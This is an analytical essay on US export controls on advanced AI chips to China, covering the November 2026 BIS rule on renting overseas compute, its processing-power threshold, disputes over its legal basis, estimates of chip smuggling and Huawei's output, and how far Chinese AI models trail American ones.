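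Supporters of sales have a stronger argument about the long term. The former congressman in Townhall recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to keep rocket technology from China. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions, which hurt the American industry. The comparison is a good warning about how customers respond to controls. But the satellite rules also burdened sales to friendly countries, so the comparison fits the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule better than a ban on selling to China.

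### The opposition in Congress

Members of both parties opposed the sales. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused Huang of putting Nvidia's profits ahead of national security, and the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Warren's claim that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. She seems to have counted approvals as sales. Her stronger point was that the government had licensed chip sales to companies the Pentagon considered military.

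Congress had tried to restrict the trade in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips before anyone sold them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill. In 2026 lawmakers tried again with three measures, which Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes:

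- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies if negotiations failed.

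The first of these began as a check on individual licences. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a version that would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain sales and let it block them by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The president could have vetoed the resolution, so Congress would usually have needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to block a sale he wanted. A ban written into law is stronger, but Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. The ban Eastland describes would therefore write his existing position into law without covering the less advanced H200.

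All three measures were in the Senate's defence bill by July. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports China's objection to them. Support grew in November after Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over possible chip smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them. The scandal made opposition to Nvidia more popular but did not affect whether licensed sales could keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

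On 3 December Scott agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill, the last approval they needed before a vote. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By then Nvidia had stopped the H200 shipments on its own, but the January rule still allowed BIS to license more.

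## November 2026: denying rented computing power for training

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was licensing H200 sales to China, Chinese companies were also renting Nvidia chips in other countries, including more powerful chips that BIS would not let them buy. On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule to restrict these rentals. In the opening summary, BIS wrote that the rule would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use advanced American chips "to train advanced SI models".

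BIS had called frontier models a danger since 2023, but had hindered their training mainly by limiting which chips a company could buy. It now also limited how much computing power a foreign data centre could supply to Chinese companies without a licence, even if those companies never took possession of a chip.

In the background section, BIS said the models it feared could support military and intelligence work. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also lists attacks on critical infrastructure and the disruption of military balances.

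Some of these harms are better reasons than others for limiting training. Designing a new weapon might take a more capable model than any that a laboratory can download. But models that can be downloaded are good enough to write false news stories in bulk, so stopping Chinese companies from training new ones would do little to hinder propagandists. Because BIS referred to what the models could support, it did not have to show that any particular company intended to help the military.

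### How renting escaped the earlier controls

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology move. When a company rents computing power, every chip can stay where it is.

BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

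Under the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023, BIS required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS did not expressly say whether this covered chips that another company bought to rent to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The National Law Review attributes this to data centres built to serve China, and probably also to smuggling.

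In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyber attacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers rather than export law. It would have informed officials about these rentals without banning them, and it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own chips.

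The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some rentals of computing power for very large training runs. In May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Instead, it warned companies that they might need a licence if they knew a model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Officials took 18 months to replace the rule. In July 2025 they were debating whether to replace it at all, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced a tiered licensing plan, but withdrew it just over a week later after the AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

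On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it still enforced the headquarters test. Exporters had asked because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test to a different section of the regulations. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not mention renting. BIS also wrote that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips. An operator with Chinese customers could easily have taken this as permission to continue.

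The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Both forecasts depend on guesses about hidden trade and future Chinese chip production. If they are even roughly right, stopping all smuggling would have denied China much less computing power than ending its access to rented data centres.

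The Information reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was also one of the driving forces behind the rule. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained the model on Nvidia servers in Thailand with the help of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. The November rule addresses only the servers, so a company could still distill an American model on chips it owned.

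### From the model's use to the capacity to train it

Suppose a Shanghai company wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for a month to train a chatbot for online shops. Under the May 2025 guidance, the data centre had to ask what the company would do with the model. If it found no sign of weapons work or military intelligence, it could go ahead. Under the November 2026 rule, the data centre needs a licence because of how much computing power the company wants to rent and where it is headquartered, even if everyone agrees the chatbot is harmless.

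A test based on computing capacity is much easier to apply than one based on use. An operator can count chips, but it can't know what a customer will do with a model next year, and a general-purpose model has no single use to investigate. BIS had faced the same difficulty with buyers in October 2022, when it stopped relying on sellers to identify military customers and restricted sales to all of China.

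The drawback is also similar. A Chinese hospital group that wants to train a large model on medical scans needs a licence on the same terms as a company that builds software for drones, because the customer's purpose no longer determines whether a licence is required. BIS promises to review applications case by case, however, so officials can still consider that purpose, and it may well determine whether they grant the licence.

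This is more lenient than the policy on purchases. A Chinese company that wants to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. If it rents the same chips from a Malaysian company, BIS considers the application on its merits. The rule could therefore stop most rentals or allow most of them, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

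The limit is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or 757 H100s. The H200 has the same TPP, which explains the figure of about 750 H100s or H200s that TechCrunch gave, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* instead gives about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips". This fits the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000:

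12,000,000 / 36,000 = 333

The two reports therefore describe the same limit using different chips. For the even faster B300, with a TPP of about 55,900, the limit is about 215 chips.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 757 H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in:

T = 10²⁶ / (757 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 3.34 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

The table gives the time for smaller runs and larger rentals.

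| Rented H100s | Combined TPP | Days for 10²⁴ operations | Days for 10²⁵ operations | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757, just within the limit | 12 million | 39 | 386 | 3,860 |
| 3,000 | 47 million | 10 | 97 | 975 |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 3 | 29 | 292 |
| 101,000 | 1.6 billion | 0.3 | 3 | 29 |

BIS described the limit as a level of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models. If an advanced model is one trained with 10²⁶ operations, no company would train it on 757 H100s. Finishing that training in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, 43 times the limit.

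The limit makes more sense for smaller jobs. A few hundred H100s are more than enough to adapt an existing open model to a new task, and they can run a finished model for many users at once. The limit is also below the few thousand H800s that DeepSeek reportedly used for training, so it would apply to a developer that got good results from a fairly small cluster.

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power without a licence. BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent in the first half of 2026. If they were all H200s, Tencent could own about 200 times as much computing power in China as a Malaysian data centre could rent to it without a licence.

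BIS applies the limit to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and work as one. This makes it harder to get round the limit by splitting a rental between sites. A cloud company that supplied a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore on a single network would be over the limit.

A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, but the slow links between providers would make the chips of little use for training a single large model. If the customer did manage to join the sites into one system, the sites might count as linked. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy and answer questions separately. The rule is therefore likely to hinder training models more than running them.

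The limit also applies to computing speed, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A data centre would need a licence to rent a company 10,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days, but not to rent it 757 H100s, which could perform the same number in 39 days. A customer willing to wait can therefore perform a lot of computation under the limit, although not enough to train one of the largest models.

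Unless BIS raises the limit, it will take fewer chips to reach it every year. If TPP continues to grow at 68.7 per cent a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit speed, the number of top chips needed to reach the limit will fall from 215 to about 45 after three years. That would be a small installation, so many more ordinary businesses with Chinese customers would need a licence.

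The weakest chips seem to fall outside the count. The control applies only to chips in the existing BIS entries, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the rule did not change the technical limits in those entries. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below those limits. A data centre could probably rent out thousands of H20s without the new licence, though training a large model on them would be expensive.

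### Customer checks and exemptions

A chip exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that a foreign data centre will exceed the limit. The exporter must therefore ask whether Chinese companies own or control any of the data centre's customers. WilmerHale says BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation if the data centre can't or won't answer. The National Law Review describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

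The BIS licence requirement also covers work that a data centre's customers do for others. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is needed even if a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners rents the chips to train a model for a company in Beijing. An operator may therefore have to know who its customers' customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may give it no right to that information.

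The obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local banks and later rents them above the limit to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already serving such customers had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a data centre that needs new chips every few years, but weaker for a company that already has all the chips it wants.

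These checks could fail in the same way as the old checks on military buyers, because a Chinese company can rent through a front company just as it can buy through one. Renting does make enforcement easier in some ways, because the chips stay in one place and the provider can keep records of who uses them. An honest provider can also cut off a customer, while a seller can't take back a chip that has reached China. If the provider is dishonest, BIS would have to learn of the rental some other way.

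The data-centre control has no exception for American companies operating abroad, but it does not seem to cover chips in the United States, because WilmerHale describes it as applying to hardware sent to foreign countries. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia without triggering the control's licence requirement. BIS might find an American provider easier to supervise, but the Chinese company could download its trained model from Virginia as easily as from Malaysia.

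BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. According to WilmerHale, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. A system designed or used to generate new content doesn't qualify.

The exemption spares a large commercial use of AI chips, and BIS said these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". That argument is convincing for missile design but less so for disinformation, which BIS had listed among the dangers, since a recommender system decides which posts and videos people see. The exemption is also hard to police, because the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a visitor to the data centre would see no difference.

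### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher-than-normal risk that buyers would divert them to China. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions and tighter export controls.

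Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need the country licence, provided their suppliers report to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The AI Diffusion Rule also favoured American operators, but it capped about 120 countries, whereas BIS has now singled out five.

BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the rescinded provisions, including the worldwide licence requirement and the only US export control on model weights. Morrison Foerster considers it important that BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, BIS would have had much less control over chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

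Under the rule, BIS restricts the computing power that Chinese companies use to train a dangerous model, but it no longer controls model weights, so sending those companies such a model does not require a licence. This is hard to reconcile with the harms BIS described. If a frontier model could help someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, a stolen or transferred copy is as dangerous as one trained on rented chips. Officials may have thought the weights control unworkable, or expected American developers to protect their models anyway.

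### Whether the 2018 Act covers renting

Before the Commerce Department published the rule, lawyers doubted that the department could regulate remote access. In August a lawyer at Baker McKenzie told The Information it was "widely acknowledged" that the department could not enforce such a regulation.

BIS answered part of this objection by requiring a licence to send chips to a data centre that will rent them out above the limit. Sending a chip abroad is plainly an export, and BIS has always been able to restrict exports because of their intended use. The 2009 advice concerned the service of providing computing power, so it does not clearly protect a company that ships the hardware.

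BIS's authority is less clear when the chips are already abroad and nobody ships anything. BIS treats a data centre's change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". This interpretation has some basis, because the EAR had already defined such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a country. WilmerHale says that BIS appears to be regulating a service provided by foreign companies, which is a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice.

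Congress had tried to remove the doubt about BIS's authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend the 2018 Act to cloud access. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. That support makes it harder to argue that BIS already had the power, but it does not prove otherwise, since an agency can support a bill simply to make its existing authority clearer.

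Even more controversially, BIS wrote that the headquarters test had already covered chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was a Chinese company, meaning one that used more than half of the computing power. It added that companies that had broken this requirement should report themselves.

This reading is plausible. If a Malaysian operator orders 10,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say the chips are "for" that company. But the reading has limits, since a data centre with three unrelated Chinese customers, each using 30 per cent of its capacity, would have no primary user.

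BIS's past record weakens its case, though. It had published advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR. Lawler told Congress that existing controls did not apply to remote access, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. When BIS restated the headquarters test in May 2026, it had an obvious opportunity to warn data centres that large rentals were illegal, but didn't. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable".

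A court may never settle the matter, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review of agency rules. Congress could settle it for the future. One of the measures senators agreed in December to include in the defence bill would directly restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

### The dispute between Commerce and Treasury

Three days before BIS announced the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses chips in Southeast Asian data centres to provide computing power to Chinese companies. Bessent said that his department, along with State, Defense and the US Trade Representative, had wanted for months to add Megaspeed to an export control list. "Commerce has the pen", he said, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting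 Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and US authorities suspect that it diverted some of them to China. BIS began investigating in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department. Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had illegally sent chips to China.

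Smuggling chips into China was already illegal, so if Megaspeed did that, the government needed evidence and enforcement more than a new rule. But Megaspeed also openly rented chips to Chinese customers, and the law on that was unclear. At $25,000 a chip, $4 billion would buy about 160,000 chips, more than 200 times the new limit if they were all H100s. Even if investigators clear Megaspeed of smuggling, it would probably need licences to keep its largest Chinese customers.

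BIS published the rule in the name of its own head, Jeffrey Kessler, but attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented and saw it as a possible breakdown in cooperation between departments, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, which relays the South China Morning Post.

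*New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) describes a contest between the Commerce Department, which promotes American sales abroad, and departments that want a tougher policy on China. President Trump did not choose between them. He said one view was that "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to do whatever was necessary, and that he could not call either wrong. He also suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with Beijing.

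Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the rule was a response to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. But The Information had reported in August that officials were preparing a rule on remote access and might show it to industry in September. The controversy may have decided the timing and helped the Treasury get its way, but it can't be why officials began the work.

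The dispute matters because the rule requires case-by-case decisions. The Commerce Department's BIS processes the licence applications, though other departments help review them. If Lutnick still favours sales, data centres may get many licences under a rule that his opponents wrote. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a CBS News report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

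### China's objection and the Shenzhen summit

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. By long-arm jurisdiction it meant applying US law to business in other countries. That description is fair, since a Malaysian company with chips in Malaysia now needs US permission to serve a Chinese customer. The US answer is that the company accepted these conditions when it bought chips made with American technology. This argument is more convincing for new purchases than for chips bought when BIS's published advice was that renting fell outside its rules.

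China also accused the United States of breaking an agreement. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt some Chinese AI developers and help the chip manufacturer SMIC. Shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI each fell by more than 6 per cent at one point on 17 November, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9 per cent. One day's trading is weak evidence of the rule's effects, but it fits the old objection that American restrictions send customers to Chinese chipmakers.

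Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations, but neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Beijing had reason to be patient. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China sees Trump as its best protection against officials who want more controls.

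The next day Trump announced, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) also quotes him as saying he wanted to sell China only "older chips". He said he could accept selling none, though China would then make its own. In a Fox News interview that week, he had suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would be the sliding scale Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

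Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Days earlier, BIS had exempted those companies from the new country licences, which makes it easier for them to build in Malaysia or Brazil. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear whether his remarks will become policy.

The summit did not lead the administration to withdraw the rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the restrictions without mentioning a suspension or change. The US-China tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February to get licences.

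## Whether chip denial has held back Chinese frontier models

Since 2023, much of the case for withholding chips has depended on the prediction that fewer chips will leave Chinese companies with less computing power, so they will build weaker models or build them later. There is good evidence that the controls have left Chinese companies with far less computing power than they would otherwise have. It is much harder to show that this has held back their best models, which have usually trailed American ones by only a few months.

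### How many chips smugglers brought in

A ban reduces the supply of chips only if buyers can't make up the shortfall illegally. Researchers use court cases, press investigations and online advertisements to estimate how many chips are smuggled. They usually express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the computing power in China and three times that of all the H20s Chinese companies imported legally before the April 2025 licence requirement.

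Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It began one calculation with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to China, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled total = A × r / d

Known smuggling allegations cover 282,000 chips. If half of those chips reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total that reached China is 282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 564,000. The total falls to 176,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling, and rises to 1.4 million if they detect only 10 per cent. Epoch's fuller model gives a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is the model's least well-supported input, because Epoch had to guess it from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

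Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the allegations. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, although prosecutors also wrote that most of the front company's orders ended up there. The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chip rentals caused the dispute between Commerce and Treasury. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, though Epoch considers it possible that none are.

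The allegations that defendants have admitted are much smaller. The plea agreement in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved most of the larger allegations in court.

For its other calculation, Epoch multiplied the number of illegal sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

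Epoch took several of those assumptions from CNAS. CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock claims implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable because sellers can easily exaggerate. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

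The CNAS median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, close to Epoch's 169,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, also within Epoch's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch used the CNAS figures for sellers.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap this large is suspicious in a product that smugglers want, although two countries can record the same trade differently for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026) also found Chinese universities and research institutes among the direct buyers of restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025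 and January 2026.

Smuggling has therefore weakened the controls considerably. But 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3 per cent of the world's total, and smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI had earlier judged that smugglers were unlikely to bring in the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American companies.

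### What Huawei and SMIC can make

China's other way around the ban is to make its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Ascend chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia.

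The Hudson Institute cites an even lower estimate from IFP, equivalent to between 220,000 and 570,000 H100s. Epoch's estimate is up to four times higher but still puts Huawei far behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations overstates the gap when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's figures, that increase would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

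Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for the 2026 chips will come from:

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Model | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 950PR | A slower type that Chinese manufacturers can supply |
| 430,000 | 910C | Samsung HBM bought before the December 2024 rule, or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | 950DT | Chinese HBM |
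| 80,000 | 950DT | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of the chips use Chinese HBM. In September 2025, Huawei announced that the 950PR would have its own HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. But Epoch infers from the chip's low memory speed and a purported photograph that Huawei probably used something closer to the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops.

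Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch divides this gap into the amount of usable memory each company can get and the computing power that each builds around a gigabyte of it:

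2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200 times

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100 times

Chinese memory manufacturers are catching up quickly, which explains the fall from 73 to 11. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels much of the gain.

Huawei also depended on foreign factories for its processors. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by getting round the controls, according to The Decoder. Each 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for up to 1.45 million chips. Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 therefore depended partly on evading the controls, which makes its production figures a weaker guide to what China could make alone.

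SMIC, which now makes most of the dies, should have enough factory space. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Quality is a more lasting problem, because SMIC can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips does.

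### American and Chinese shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent.

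Neither estimate is complete. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. China's data centres are less open to outside researchers, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's supercomputer data for China as a lower bound. Epoch's record of chip owners at first left out smuggled chips, but Epoch added an estimate for them on 30 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

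A country's share also depends on whether researchers count chips by location, owner or user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so it lists OpenAI and Anthropic with little computing power. Counting by location would assign a Malaysian data centre's chips to Malaysia even if its only customer were Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both smuggled and rented chips, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch's smuggling report implies about 2 million inside China at the end of 2025.

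These gaps in the data are too small to overturn the American lead. Even if Chinese companies had twice the 10 per cent that Epoch found, and all the extra chips came out of the American share, that share would still be three times as large as China's.

China's chips are also spread across smaller sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which American developers might attempt at the start of 2027, would take it two and a half years.

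### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests of AI models into a single score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that held the top score was American, and Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, according to Epoch. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, just above the 144.9 of OpenAI's o4-mini from April. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

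In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open models and closed American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short problems and also had it try to break into simulated company networks. Breaking into one network completely required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

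On the short problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it was closer to seven months behind. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for the open models of 2025, so the Chinese developers seem to be catching up. But AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also noted that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, which neither Chinese model had matched.

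Epoch AI found a similar gap of four months between the best open and closed models since January 2026, across all the abilities in its index. It sorted the models by openness rather than nationality, so this is only indirect evidence about China.

The gap can look very different depending on who chooses the tests. Moonshot released a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to The Decoder, K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on finding and exploiting software flaws.

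None of these figures shows how much of the gap the chip controls caused. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first country-wide controls, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before them. Chinese developers might have been several months behind even without the controls. The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same, if the leaders' progress speeds up.

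Epoch's estimates of training compute suggest that the link between chips and model quality is fairly loose:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
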